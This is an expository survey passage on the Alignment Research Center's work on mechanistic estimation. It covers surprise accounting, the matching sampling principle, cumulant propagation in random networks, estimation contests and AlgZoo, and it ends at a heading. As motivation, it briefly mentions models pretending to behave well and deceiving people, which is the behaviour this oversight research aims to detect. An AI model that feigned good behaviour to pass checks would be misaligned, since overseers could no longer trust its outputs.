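The mirrored circuit is an example, though not one that ARC uses for this purpose. Listing its 15 gates and 30 possible places for a NOT gate takes 45 bits. If the lower half is a negated copy of the upper half, we need only 21 bits for the upper half, plus a rule for building the rest, which is the same for larger mirrored circuits. The saving of 24 bits is close to the 23 bits of structure measured by surprise accounting.

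ARC works the idea out for networks that can run any program, so that θ is itself a program. It calls θ efficiently compressible if a much shorter program can rebuild θ in time proportional to θ's length and then run it. The plan has two steps:

- Find an estimator that needs no advice and is accurate for every program that has no efficient compression.
- For any other program, let π be an efficient compression that cannot be compressed further. The estimator checks that π rebuilds θ, and then applies the method from the first step to π.

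Since π and θ compute the same thing, an accurate estimate for π is also accurate for θ. For the first step, ARC hopes that a method that works for random programs will work for every program that cannot be compressed, because such a program has no structure that could make its estimates inaccurate. ARC has not shown this, and it is unsure whether a process running in parallel with training would have enough time to find the compression.

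The time limit on rebuilding matters, as the Alignment Research Center (ARC) illustrates with AlphaZero, a network that learned board games by playing against itself. The rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed determine all of its weights. A short program can therefore produce the weights, which gives AlphaZero a very low Kolmogorov complexity, but the program has to repeat the entire training. An estimator with little time can learn almost nothing from it about how AlphaZero plays. ARC tentatively suggests that the advice should be a series of programs, each longer and faster than the one before.

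Compressed length also doesn't separate structure from noise. A random string has a Kolmogorov complexity close to its full length, even though the only thing worth knowing about it is that it's random. ARC therefore also draws on sophistication, which is roughly the length of the shortest program that specifies a set in which the string is a typical member. For a mirrored circuit, the set could be all circuits whose lower half is a negated copy of the upper half. The program for that set contains the copying rule but not the 21 random bits. An estimator that worked for typical members of the set could then handle a circuit that looked very unusual among circuits in general.

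### What has to go into the explanation?

A limit on length forces a choice about what to include. In 2025, after leaving ARC, Matolcsi argued that how to make this choice was an unsolved problem, and that ARC's plans were likely to fail because of it. ARC recommends his critique to readers who want to understand the objections to its research.

Matolcsi starts with facts that a network learns from its data. For example, the language model GPT-2 continues "Barack" with "Obama" because the training text does. The text has this pattern because of American politics, not because of anything in the network, so an explanation of the network should take this pattern as given. But if explanations may take any regularity as given, they could also assume that "the model behaves well whenever we ask it to". ARC wants this behavior explained, because the model might be pretending.

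While Matolcsi was there, ARC planned to score explanations with a loss function rather than draw a line between the two kinds of fact. An optimizer would devote a limited computing budget to whatever improved the score most, which Matolcsi calls capacity allocation. Suppose a model contains the facts that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but no theory that connects them. By most standards, an explanation that derives both from gravity is better than one that lists them separately. It would also score better under surprise accounting, once the theory covers enough facts to save more bits than it takes to state. The optimizer might then use its whole budget rediscovering Newton's physics, which the model doesn't contain, and never reach the part of the model responsible for deceiving people.

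One answer is that ordinary training already solves the same problem. Nobody tells a language model which facts to memorize and which to derive from something more general, yet reducing the loss leads it to a workable mixture. But training only has to make the model perform well. An explanation also has to cover deception reliably, even where deception contributes nothing to performance, without using capacity on everything else that doesn't matter for performance.

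ARC gave a different answer in 2026, apparently written by Paul Christiano, who announced in *Returning to ARC* that he was back as executive director. ARC now thinks it can avoid capacity allocation within the network because it no longer chooses π to explain particular behaviors. For a network with a trillion parameters, it hopes to learn a single π of about the same size during training that helps answer typical questions about the network.

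Carefully chosen questions may need a longer explanation. According to ARC, a very specific question that takes $n$ bits to state may require another $n$ bits of advice. This is plausible because there are about a million 20-bit questions, so we should expect one of them to have an answer that is a one-in-a-million fluke. General knowledge of the network's structure won't reveal which one it is, but 20 more bits can.

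π leaves out details that have no structure, and the estimator computes them instead. ARC gives the example of a circuit with 100 input bits whose output depends only on the first ten, and which outputs 1 for 49% of the 1,024 possible patterns of those ten bits, for no particular reason. π therefore specifies only that the other 90 bits don't matter, and the estimator runs the 1,024 cases. If it has time for only some of them, it counts the rest as half 0 and half 1. Enumeration is legitimate here because π has reduced $2^{100}$ cases to $2^{10}$, and there is nothing left to explain about those.

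ARC has also become stricter about what counts as a brute fact. It once expected to accept rules of thumb such as "a queen is worth nine pawns" without explanation. It now holds that everything a purely computational system does has an explanation, so an estimator should be able to deduce how much less often a chess program wins without its queen. Only facts about data from an unknown source may remain unexplained, and ARC prefers these to be as simple as possible. For example, "Obama follows Barack" is simple and takes up a tiny part of a model, but ARC would reject "this model always behaves well" as a fact about the data because it is about as complicated as the model itself.

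This answers part of Matolcsi's objection. If π describes the whole network, nobody has to decide in advance which of the network's mechanisms might hide deception. But ARC concedes that it must still decide which facts about the data to model. It would like to model roughly the facts that the network has learned, but has postponed most of this work until it can explain networks in purely computational settings. Matolcsi said he was no longer close enough to the research to respond in detail.

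The two sides also differ on whether anyone can find such a π. Matolcsi put the chance that ARC's full plan would work at about 0%. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano thinks explanations very likely exist, but gives less than even odds that finding them is not much harder than finding the behavior they explain. He puts ARC's chance of reaching its most ambitious goals in time at about 10%.

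## How much time may the checker use?

Sampling can estimate a network's average loss in polynomial time without any explanation, so a polynomial time limit is too loose for questions about averages. In 2025 ARC replaced it with the matching sampling principle, which allows an algorithm as much time as random sampling would need to reach a given accuracy, and requires it to be at least as accurate without sampling.

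### The time that sampling takes

Let $M_\theta$ be a network with parameters $\theta$ that turns an $n$-bit input $x$ into a number. The task is to estimate its average output over all $2^n$ inputs, $\mathbb{E}_x[M_\theta(x)]$. If the output is 1 for a catastrophe and 0 otherwise, this average is the probability of a catastrophe.

Sampling estimates the network's average output by running it on random inputs and averaging the results. With $1/\varepsilon^2$ inputs, the expected squared error is $\varepsilon^2$ times the variance, a measure of how widely single outputs spread around their average. For example, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ takes 10,000 runs. If the network outputs 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, the variance is 0.25 and the estimate is typically off by 0.005.

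ARC's first version of the principle says that every architecture M has an estimator $G_M$, and every θ has an advice string π at most proportional to θ in length, such that for every $\varepsilon > 0$:

- $G_M(\theta, \pi, \varepsilon)$ runs in time $O\!\left(\frac{1}{\varepsilon^2}\,\mathrm{Time}(M_\theta)\right)$.
- Its squared error is at most that of sampling: $\left(G_M(\theta,\pi,\varepsilon) - \mathbb{E}_x[M_\theta(x)]\right)^2 \le \varepsilon^2\,\mathrm{Var}_x[M_\theta(x)]$.
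- It is mechanistic, which roughly means that it deduces the estimate from the network's structure.

$G_M$ takes the place of the verifier V, but it returns a number instead of accepting or rejecting, and it assumes its advice is correct. In *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) proposes defining an explanation as a string that makes such deductive estimates possible. He prefers this to ARC's earlier work on bits of surprise because it ties explanations to something useful.

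ARC hopes that a mechanistic estimator that never does worse than sampling will do much better on networks with a lot of structure. For example, suppose a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. Sampling would take about $10^{18}$ runs to produce one catastrophe. Someone who knew about the three conditions could estimate each separately with about a million runs and multiply the results.

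### Advice that states the answer

The first version has the loophole from the previous section, where π is just the answer. For a yes-or-no network with 100 input bits, the exact average fits in 101 bits, and $G_M$ can copy it out with no error, whatever ε is. Somebody would have to run the network on every input to find that average, but the definition doesn't include the work of writing π.

ARC's repair is to ask many questions about the same network, which now takes two inputs, a context $c$ and the usual $x$, and each context poses its own question: what is the average output over $x$, given $c$? For a language model, $c$ could be the start of a prompt and $x$ the rest. π may depend on θ but not on $c$, which is drawn at random. In the final statement, the limits on length and time stay the same, $G_M$ also reads $c$, and the error condition becomes

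$$\mathbb{E}_c\!\left[\left(G_M(\theta,\pi,c,\varepsilon) - \mathbb{E}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\right)^2\right] \le \varepsilon^2\,\mathbb{E}_c\!\left[\mathrm{Var}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\right].$$

This rules out stored answers only if there are far more contexts than π can store answers for. A 10-bit context allows 1,024 questions, and π can list all the answers if θ is reasonably large. A 100-bit context allows about $10^{30}$ questions, so a list of any feasible length covers almost none of them.

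The error condition applies to the average over contexts because requiring accuracy for every context would be too strict. For example, $M$ might treat $c$ as a program and run it on $x$. $G_M$ would then have to estimate the average output of an arbitrary program, with no advice about it.

Two variants of the principle use programs in this way. In the first, θ is a program that must stop after a million steps, and a single estimator must work for all such programs. Solving this case would solve it for every architecture, because any network can be rewritten as a program that is longer than the network's own θ by only a fixed amount. In the second, $c$ is the program and θ is empty, so there is no advice. ARC calls this version arguably bold. Every program has some chance of being drawn, so the estimates must approach the right answer for all of them as the time limit grows. Such an estimator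 would probably have to search for structure systematically.

### Enumeration as part of an explanation

ARC supports the principle with the circuit from the previous section, which has 100 input bits. The circuit outputs 1 on 49% of inputs, while a simple heuristic argument predicts 50%. Detecting this difference by sampling takes about 10,000 runs. ARC considers two kinds of structure that could account for the difference.

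First, gates share inputs. For example, the circuit ($x_1$ AND $x_2$) AND ($x_2$ AND $x_3$) outputs 1 on one input in eight. Treating the two brackets as independent gives one in sixteen, because it counts $x_2$ twice. If π lists the repeated input, the estimator can correct this estimate without running the circuit.

The second, described in the previous section, is that only the first ten bits matter, so the estimator runs all 1,024 of their possible patterns. The 49% figure is then a matter of chance. If each pattern's output were a coin flip, the number of ones would typically differ from 512 by about 16, and here it differs by only 10.

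If the checker has time for only 512 of the patterns, ARC expects counting each of the rest as one half to be only somewhat more accurate than sampling. The figures below are not ARC's, and they assume that the 1,024 outputs behave like independent coin flips.

| Runs allowed | Expected squared error of sampling | Expected squared error of partial enumeration |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.0039 | 0.00023 |
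| 512 | 0.00049 | 0.00012 |
| 1,024 | 0.00024 | 0 |

The advantage over sampling is smallest at 512 runs, where sampling has four times the squared error. At that point, most of the remaining uncertainty comes from chance, which no explanation can reduce. This is why ARC asks only for performance that matches sampling in general.

When $1/\varepsilon^2$ reaches the number of inputs, the time limit allows full enumeration, and π can be empty. For a network with 20 input bits, this happens when ε is about 0.001. Enumeration gives an exact result, whereas a million random samples would miss about 37% of the inputs and repeat others. Full enumeration also counts as mechanistic, since it leaves no unseen inputs to make assumptions about.

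Enumeration still fails the principle as a whole, because the same estimator and the same π must also work at $\varepsilon = 1$, where there is time for only about one run. As with a polynomial limit, this holds only for a growing family of networks that share one constant. Otherwise, the $O$ in the time limit would allow a constant of $2^{100}$ for networks with 100 input bits.

### A hundred ones in a row

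Suppose a simple heuristic argument suggests that a network's average output is 0, and π contains nothing else about the network's structure. The estimator runs the network on a hundred inputs, and the output is 1 every time. ARC holds that the estimate should then be $100/2^n$. The hundred observed outputs add 100 to the sum over all $2^n$ inputs, and the other outputs are still estimated at 0 because nothing in π connects them to the observed ones. For $n = 100$ the estimate is about $8 \times 10^{-29}$, whereas averaging the samples would give 1.

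If the network does output 1 on every input, the sampler is right and the mechanistic estimate is almost as wrong as it could be. The error condition rules this out, because a constant output has zero variance and the estimate must therefore be exact. ARC accepts this requirement because it believes that a short explanation exists whenever a network always outputs 1, and a mechanistic estimator may answer 1 once π supplies that explanation. For the mirrored circuit, the list of matching gates would be enough. The matching sampling principle therefore depends on the same assumption as the no-coincidence conjecture.

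### What does "mechanistic" rule out?

In 2025 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) proposed that an estimator is mechanistic if it avoids random and pseudorandom sampling, a rule of thumb that ARC admitted was not entirely correct. In 2026 ARC gave a different test, under which a mechanistic estimator must never rely on the assumption that unexamined behavior resembles examined behavior. This applies to the network's parts as well as its outputs. For example, if two neurons are correlated on a hundred sampled inputs, the estimator must not infer from this that they are correlated in general.

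Under the new test, an estimator may choose inputs at random. The Alignment Research Center illustrates this with the numbers up to $2^{30}$, scoring each as $+1$ if it has an even number of prime factors and $-1$ if it has an odd number. If we presume that the two scores are equally common and that each number's score is unrelated to the others, the estimate of the average score starts at zero. Checking $m$ random numbers then changes the estimate by the sum of their scores divided by $2^{30}$. A sampler would divide the same sum by $m$.

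If the presumption is right, the true average is typically about 0.00003 away from zero, so the starting guess of zero is better than a sample of a million numbers, which would be off by about 0.001. The estimate could be terrible if the presumption is wrong. The Alignment Research Center noted that mathematicians had proved the two cases equally common in the long run, but had not proved the independence. It said the independence would follow from the Riemann hypothesis, which does at least imply that the average is about as small as independence would suggest.

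The test makes an exception for data. An estimator may learn from examples how often people ask for homework help, because no one can deduce this from the network. The Alignment Research Center justifies the exception by arguing that training has optimized the network's parameters to look good to us, and perhaps to fool us, while nothing has optimized the world in that way.

A mechanistic estimate can be crude. Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* gives the example of estimating, before any analysis, that a model choosing among ten numbers will be right 10% of the time. The formal conditions are meant to exclude such estimates.

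### A stored sample meets the formal conditions

However, those conditions still allow sampling. The following argument is not ARC's. Let π be a random seed. $G_M$ uses it to generate $m$ inputs, runs the network on them, and returns the average output. A standard construction turns a seed of $2n$ bits into up to $2^n$ pairwise independent inputs. Pairwise independence is enough to give the same squared error as ordinary sampling.

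Averaged over all seeds and contexts, the squared error is then the average variance divided by $m$, which is exactly what the error condition allows. At least one seed must have an error no larger than this average, and π can be that seed. Since π has to work for every ε, it should contain one seed each for 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on up to $2^n$ inputs. For $n = 100$, these seeds take about 20,000 bits, compared with 160,000 bits for a single layer of 100 by 100 weights at 16 bits per weight.

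This estimator satisfies the limits on length, time and error for every such network, though π contains nothing about how the network works. Random contexts don't help, because a seed can be good on average over contexts without storing any answers. If $G_M$ had fixed pseudorandom inputs built in and received no advice, it could fail for some θ, just as a fixed list of texts could fail for some transformers.

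Without the word "mechanistic", the principle is therefore an easy theorem that has nothing to do with explanation. ARC's test excludes the stored sample, because returning its average assumes that the other inputs behave similarly. Advice stating that the sample is representative is harder to exclude, because the statement is true and $G_M$ arguably deduces its estimate from it. ARC would presumably answer that π should not report luck in θ that arose by accident, but this is another informal rule.

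Hilton said that a formal definition would make the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) work much easier. He added that ARC can confidently classify most cases and sees very few borderline ones, though other people can't yet check its verdicts. A public contest in 2026 dealt with this difficulty by using human judges. AIcrowd, which hosts the contest, ranks estimators by accuracy within a fixed computing budget and allows any method, including sampling. According to ARC's *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* (2026), ARC awards separate prizes of $10,000 and $20,000, at its discretion, to the method that most improves its understanding. It prefers "mechanistic" ideas but is also interested in clever sampling methods that rely on structural observations.

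### Cleverer ways of sampling

The principle uses the simplest kind of sampling. Importance sampling instead draws inputs from a distribution that makes a rare event common, then corrects for this by weighting each result by the input's original probability divided by its new one. Suppose a network outputs 1 only if 20 particular bits are all 1, which happens for about one input in a million. If we set each of those bits to 1 with a probability of 95%, the network outputs 1 in 36% of draws. A hundred draws are then enough to estimate the original probability to within about 13%.

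Hilton said that the strongest form of the principle would require a mechanistic estimator to beat every sampling method, including this one. ARC's reason is that clever sampling gets its advantage from structure in the network, and the estimator can use the same structure. In the example, anyone who knows that all 20 bits must be 1 can calculate the probability as $2^{-20}$ without drawing any inputs.

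ARC has also sketched a derivation from the principle itself. It treats any sampling method whose estimates are right on average as a new network M′. The input of M′ is the method's coin flips and its output is the method's estimate, so M′ has the same average output as the original network, and one run of M′ is one use of the method. Applied to M′ with $\varepsilon = 1$, the principle implies that there is a mechanistic estimator that takes about as long as one use of the sampling method and has no more squared error than a single estimate from that method has on average.

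The derivation has a gap. It needs one estimator that works for any number of samples, but the principle only guarantees a separate estimator for each architecture, and M′ becomes a different architecture each time the method draws more samples. The same gap appears when ARC tries to remove ε from the principle by letting M′ be the average of $m$ ordinary runs.

A reader of ARC's post objected that its examples show only that understanding structure is useful, and a sampler can exploit structure too. ARC's methods could even help design better importance samplers. The objection is fair about accuracy, and in ARC's own tests on small transformers, importance sampling did better than methods that used the network's internals. ARC's case for avoiding sampling altogether rests more on safety, because a network trained to look good may behave well on every example anyone thinks to sample.

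In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) extend the claim to any estimation procedure, provided that the mechanistic estimator has access to the training history or whatever other process selected the parameters. The conjecture, which they call bold, implies that someone could accurately estimate how often one chess program beats another without having them play, by reasoning about the rules and the strengths and weaknesses of their strategies.

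### Finding the explanation during training

The principle covers only the existence of π, which is of little use if nobody can find it. ARC therefore has a second version, "train and explain". A training algorithm T turns a string of random bits $s$ into parameters θ. The bits determine the starting weights and the order of the training data. For every T there must be an explaining algorithm E that turns the same $s$ into π, in time at most proportional to T's. The error condition is the same, except that it also averages over $s$.

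Because E receives $s$, it can follow training step by step and build up π as T builds up structure in θ. If E takes as long as T, explaining the network doubles the total computation time, which ARC considers a small sacrifice for avoiding a catastrophe. The original principle is the special case in which neither algorithm has a time limit, so T can pick the worst possible θ and E can pick the most helpful π.

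The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares the plan to a proof by induction. The base case is a network with random weights, which needs no advice. The inductive step is an algorithm that updates π after each training step. One idea is for π to be a compression of the weights, as in the previous section, but the Alignment Research Center concedes this doesn't quite work as stated. A network might begin by putting its weights through a one-way function, which is easy to compute but hard to reverse. The useful compression could then be of the function's output rather than the weights.

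The time limit on E also allows enumeration. If $c$ and $x$ have 20 bits each, E can compute the average for every context in about $10^{12}$ runs, and a training run on a trillion examples is long enough for that. This version doesn't limit the length of π separately, so E could store all million averages in it. As $c$ and $x$ get longer, the table becomes impossible, but E can still store seeds. It could output the same seeds after every training run, using ones chosen in advance to work well on average for T.

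### Should the estimator check its advice?

In the no-coincidence conjecture, V must reject nearly all random circuits, whatever advice it receives. The matching sampling principle has no such requirement, so false advice may lead $G_M$ to a wrong estimate. One of ARC's two reasons for accepting this in the training version is that the error condition already guarantees accurate estimates, on average over training runs, when $G_M$ uses the advice that E produces.

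Some true advice is also impossible to check quickly. Suppose T tries many random networks and keeps one whose average output is unusually high by chance. E has followed the search and can report in π that the network was selected for being lucky. $G_M$ can't quickly confirm this, because nothing in the network's structure shows it. π should normally leave out luck, but ARC allows this report because the luck results from training rather than accident. ARC also allows π, under the original principle, to include the claim that θ is the unluckiest choice possible.

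Requiring checkable advice would mean giving $G_M$ more time. ARC's suggestion is

$$O\!\left(\frac{|\theta|}{\varepsilon^2}\,\mathrm{Time}(M_\theta)\right),$$

where $|\theta|$ is the length of θ. An example that is not ARC's shows where the extra factor comes from. Suppose that each θ of 1,000 bits gives an unrelated random yes-or-no function of 20 input bits. The average output of such a function is typically within 0.0005 of one half. But there are $2^{1000}$ functions, and the most extreme has an average about 0.018 away from one half, or 37 standard deviations.

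A sampler would detect this within a few thousand runs. An estimator that assumes only that the function is random counts every unchecked input as one half, so after half a million runs it is still off by about 0.009. The square of the largest deviation grows in proportion to $|\theta|$, and the extra time makes up for this. For a network with a trillion parameters, the extra time is a factor of at least a trillion, which ARC doesn't expect to be feasible.

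Random contexts make this kind of bad luck matter less. Choosing among $2^{1000}$ functions can make one average extremely unusual, but not all $10^{30}$ at once. The final error condition depends only on the mean squared error of these averages.

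## What have estimators achieved in the time that sampling takes?

Most tests of the matching sampling principle so far use networks with random weights. For wide networks of this kind with few layers, estimators that never run the network can beat sampling by a factor of about a thousand. For trained networks, ARC reports matching sampling only on models with at most 32 parameters.

### Passing cumulants through a random network

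Wu and colleagues studied ReLU multilayer perceptrons with $n$ neurons in each layer, built like Dunbar and Aaronson's random networks. The weights are drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance $2/n$, and each input is a list of $n$ numbers drawn from the standard normal distribution. The task is to estimate a given network's average output from its weights. Checking every input is impossible because the inputs are real numbers. Even at 32 bits per number, a network of width 256 would have $2^{8192}$ possible inputs, or about $10^{2466}$.

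Their method, cumulant propagation, calculates how the values in each layer are distributed. In the first layer, each neuron's weighted sum follows a bell curve with mean zero. If its standard deviation is σ, its average after ReLU is $\sigma/\sqrt{2\pi}$, or about 0.4σ. Multiplying these averages by the second layer's weights gives the exact average of each weighted sum in that layer.

The sums in the second layer no longer follow a bell curve exactly, so the method describes them by their cumulants. The first-order cumulants are the averages, and the second-order cumulants are the variances and covariances. Cumulants of third and higher order measure departures from a bell curve, for which they are all zero. For two quantities, the definition gives

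$$\mathbb{E}[XY] = \kappa[X]\,\kappa[Y] + \kappa[X,Y].$$

Setting $\kappa[X,Y]$ to zero gives the presumption of independence from the first section. Cumulants are therefore corrections to that presumption.

The method tracks cumulants up to a chosen order $K$:

- It starts from the inputs, whose variances are 1 and whose other cumulants are 0.
- At each set of weights, it computes the cumulants of the new sums as weighted sums of the old cumulants. This step adds no error.
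- At each ReLU, it approximates the function by the first few terms of a series of Hermite polynomials and drops cumulants above order $K$.
- At the output, it returns the first-order cumulants.

Dropping terms works because two different neurons in a wide random network have a small covariance, typically of order $1/\sqrt{n}$. A single neuron's variance does not shrink as the network gets wider, so the method needs a more careful calculation wherever the same neuron appears more than once in a cumulant. With this calculation, the mean squared error falls in proportion to $1/n^K$. When Wu and colleagues removed it, the error stopped falling with width.

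### The theorem and the measurements

Wu and colleagues proved that, for a fixed number of layers, the fastest version of their method has a mean squared error of order $\varepsilon^2$ and takes time $O(n/\varepsilon^2)$. Sampling takes time of order $n^2/\varepsilon^2$, so the method's speed advantage grows in proportion to the width $n$. The theorem assumes that $\varepsilon^2$ is at most of order $1/n^2$, but no smaller than some fixed power of $1/n$. It also assumes polynomial activation functions, which excludes ReLU, though Wu and colleagues believe they could remove this condition with more work.

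The theorem proves only part of the matching sampling principle, even for random networks, because the principle covers every ε. Nobody knows whether a mechanistic estimator can match sampling when the number of layers grows without limit, or when ε shrinks while the width stays fixed.

Wu and colleagues also tested ReLU networks, using about 17 billion runs per network to find the true averages. At width 256, their best versions beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, they did worse than sampling once $K$ reached 4. These comparisons count arithmetic operations. The Alignment Research Center says its code often takes longer to run than sampling, because it made no serious attempt to optimize the code for the hardware.

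To test rare events, Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU with a check of whether the sum exceeds 3. Sampling with 5,695 runs is worse than guessing zero once the probability falls below one in 5,695. With a similar amount of computation, cumulant propagation had a relative error below 30% at probabilities a hundred times lower, about one in 570,000. It beat all the other methods tested down to a probability of nearly one in 57 million. However, the networks had random weights, unlike the one- to four-layer transformers in the tests Hilton described, where importance sampling did best.

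### A contest on deeper networks

*Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), acknowledges that ARC's methods break down as networks get deeper and invites others to improve on them. Contestants submit a program that reads the weights of a random ReLU network and estimates each neuron's average output. A program's score is its mean squared error in the last layer multiplied by the share of the computing budget it uses, with a lower limit on that share. The lowest score wins.

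The sizes and budgets below come from AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026) and *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026). The last column is calculated from those figures.

| Round | Width | Layers | Budget in operations | Ordinary runs that the budget allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | 256 | 8 | $6.8 \times 10^{10}$ | about 65,000 |
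| Phase 1 | 256 | 32 | $2.72 \times 10^{11}$ | about 65,000 |
| Phase 2 | 1,024 | 16 | $2.2 \times 10^{12}$ | about 65,000 |

According to AIcrowd, the best methods in Phase 1 tended to be variations of sampling. *A technique census of Phase 1*, a participant's survey, reports that the gain from the organizers' third-order method fell from 46-fold at 4 layers to 1.3-fold at 32 layers.

The strong samplers also used the networks' structure. Doubling the input to one of these networks doubles its output, so an estimator can average over the input's length exactly and sample only its direction. Several teams replaced random directions with a fixed, evenly spread set of 66,048. An update to *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026) describes an improved form of cumulant propagation that cut the third-order method's error by 77%, but the error was still about eight times that of the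 evenly spread directions.

The organizers then made the networks wider and shallower so that cumulant methods could compete. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the error of their method is at most a constant times $(L/n)^K$, where $L$ is the number of hidden layers. The ratio $L/n$ fell from 1/8 in Phase 1 to 1/64 in Phase 2, which lowers the conjectured bound by a factor of 512 for $K = 3$.

Phase 2 closed on October 17, 2026. The public leaderboard showed a large change in September, but the final ranking depends on a separate run on unseen networks. *Everything we tried*, by 504aldo, describes an entry based on cumulant propagation that was in about tenth place and scored roughly 200 times better than pure sampling. It used a quarter of the budget, while the published third-order algorithm would have needed 3.7 times the whole budget. The leading entries' methods were not public.

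One step in 504aldo's program estimates fourth-order cumulants from covariances, using one number per layer that was fitted to eight networks. The step halved the error, but 504aldo does not know why the relationship holds. An estimator can therefore be accurate even if nobody can explain every step. Using the fitted numbers on other random networks also assumes that those networks resemble the eight, which is close to the kind of inference that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) rules out in its definition of "mechanistic". For its separate prize for algorithmic ideas, ARC says it is less interested in methods that rely heavily on fine-tuned constants.

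### Random products

ARC has also tried other computations with random parameters. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* considers averages of the form

$$\mathbb{E}_x[F(c_1,x)\,F(c_2,x)\cdots F(c_k,x)],$$

where the $c_i$ are random and $F$ is a simple function. Three problems fit this form:

- **Half-spaces.** Each factor is 1 if $x$ lies on a given side of a random plane through the origin, and 0 otherwise. The average is the probability that all $k$ neurons in a one-layer random network are active.
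- **Random logical formulas.** Each factor is 1 if $x$ satisfies a random condition on three variables. The average is the share of all assignments that satisfy every condition.
- **Permanents.** Each factor is an entry of a random table of zeros and ones, and $x$ determines which entries to multiply. The average is the permanent divided by $n!$.

The estimator multiplies in one factor at a time and simplifies the result after each step, keeping information that later steps need. For example, the conditions "$x_1$ OR $x_2$ OR $x_3$" and "NOT $x_1$ OR $x_4$ OR $x_5$" each hold for 7/8 of assignments. Treating them as independent gives $(7/8)^2$, or 76.6%, for both together. The correct share is 75%, because the first fails only when $x_1$ is false and the second only when it is true, so they never fail together. The estimator can correct for this if it stores how the first condition depends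 on $x_1$. Because the distribution of the remaining factors is known, ARC can work out in advance which information of this kind will usually matter most.

This approach roughly matches or beats sampling for half-spaces and formulas, up to logarithmic factors. It falls further short of sampling for permanents of matrices of zeros and ones. For matrices of random plus and minus ones, matching sampling is trivial because the products in the permanent are uncorrelated.

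None of these estimators needs an advice string π. These problems have no θ for π to describe, because all their parameters are random and belong to the context $c$, which the estimator reads. Random multilayer perceptrons similarly have no learned structure for π to describe, because nobody selected their weights for what the network does. Success on random instances therefore doesn't test whether a short π can capture what training adds, or whether anyone can find such a π.

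### What changes when weights are trained

For a network with one hidden layer and no activation function at the output, the formula $\sigma/\sqrt{2\pi}$ gives the exact average of each hidden neuron for any weights, random or not, as long as the inputs follow the standard bell curve. The output averages are weighted sums of these hidden averages.

Estimates can go wrong as soon as a network has a second hidden layer, as in this example, which is not ARC's. Suppose training makes a second-layer neuron depend on a single first-layer neuron, so that its sum is $-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)$. This is never positive, so the second neuron always outputs 0. A method that uses only the sum's average and variance, and treats it as a bell curve, estimates an average output of about 0.09. This hardly ever happens in a wide random network, because each sum has many small contributions.

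The Alignment Research Center expects certain higher-order departures from a bell curve to matter much more in trained networks than in random ones. It suspects that π could specify which of them the estimator should track, but has not yet worked out how.

Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a network of width 8 to imitate a random network of width 16. They reduced the estimated error instead of an error measured on samples. This worked, but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training. They suggest that the estimates may become less reliable as training moves the weights away from random values.

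### AlgZoo

In January 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) released AlgZoo, a collection of trained models with between 8 and 1,408 parameters. ARC has spent the most time on the models that find the position of the second-largest number in a list. These models read the numbers one at a time, update a few hidden neurons after each, and then give every position a score.

The smallest model in the case study has 10 parameters and has to pick the smaller of two numbers. It is wrong about once in 13,000 attempts. The difference between its two scores is $a_0x_0 - a_1x_1$, where the coefficients are positive and their values depend on which of six regions of the plane the input is in. In four regions, knowing which coefficient is larger is enough to prove that the model is always right. In the other two, the coefficients agree to within about one part in $2^{11}$, so the model is wrong only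 when the two numbers are nearly equal. These coefficients give the error rate in a handful of operations, whereas sampling would take tens of thousands of runs.

ARC considers a model fully understood if it has a mechanistic estimate whose total surprise is as low as the number of bits of optimization that selected the model. Here the explanation takes about 40 bits: 14 for the signs and sizes of the weights, 4 for the comparisons in the first four regions, and 22 for the near-equality in the other two. ARC finds it plausible that training used about as many bits of optimization, so it considers this model fully understood.

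The analysis enumerates regions instead of inputs. ARC calls it "pretty 'brute force'" and would not accept it for a much deeper model. The number of regions can grow exponentially with depth, so a list of them would soon have more bits of surprise than the weights contain and take longer to check than sampling takes.

The following calculation, which is not ARC's, shows how quickly both kinds of enumeration become impossible. It assumes that each input number has 32 bits and that the machine performs $10^{15}$ operations per second, as before. Each region corresponds to a pattern of which neurons are active at each step, so there are at most as many regions as patterns.

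| Parameters | Numbers read | Possible inputs | Time to run them all | Possible activity patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | $2 \times 10^{19}$ | 6 days | 16 |
| 32 | 3 | $8 \times 10^{28}$ | 350 million years | 4,096 |
| 432 | 10 | $2 \times 10^{96}$ | $4 \times 10^{77}$ years | $10^{48}$ |

The 32-parameter model is right 98.5% of the time. ARC used approximate symmetries to reduce the number of cases, and its estimate is roughly as efficient as sampling. ARC thinks it more or less fully understands this model, but is less sure than it is for the smallest one.

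The 432-parameter model has 16 hidden neurons and is right 95.3% of the time. ARC worked out roughly what five of the neurons do. One holds the largest number so far, leaving out the most recent, and another holds how much the most recent number exceeds that maximum. After the model reads 3 and then 5, these two neurons hold 3 and 2. Other neurons compute similar maxima that leave out a different number. ARC used this idea to build a model by hand, with 22 hidden neurons, that is right 99% of the time.

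ARC has not been able to turn these findings into an estimate of the trained model's accuracy that is competitive with sampling. Most of the other 11 neurons have dense connections, and the descriptions of the first five are approximations whose errors ARC has not accounted for. Sampling 10,000 runs takes fewer than $10^8$ operations and typically gives the accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points. ARC would consider it a major breakthrough to match this performance mechanistically.

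ARC has posed the problem as a public challenge. An estimate for one model could be right by chance, so ARC proposes averaging the squared error over many copies of the model, each with enough random noise added to its weights to change the accuracy significantly. It expects a successful method to combine descriptions of neurons with checks of separate cases, and to find most of them by algorithm.

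## How much shorter than exhaustive checking are proofs built on a network's mechanism?

ARC's estimators give a best guess of a network's average output. A compact proof gives a guarantee, such as a lower bound on the network's accuracy, and takes much less computation than running the network on every input. The method counts enumeration as a valid but very long proof, and measures how much shorter a proof can be if it uses knowledge of how the network works.

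### What counts as a proof

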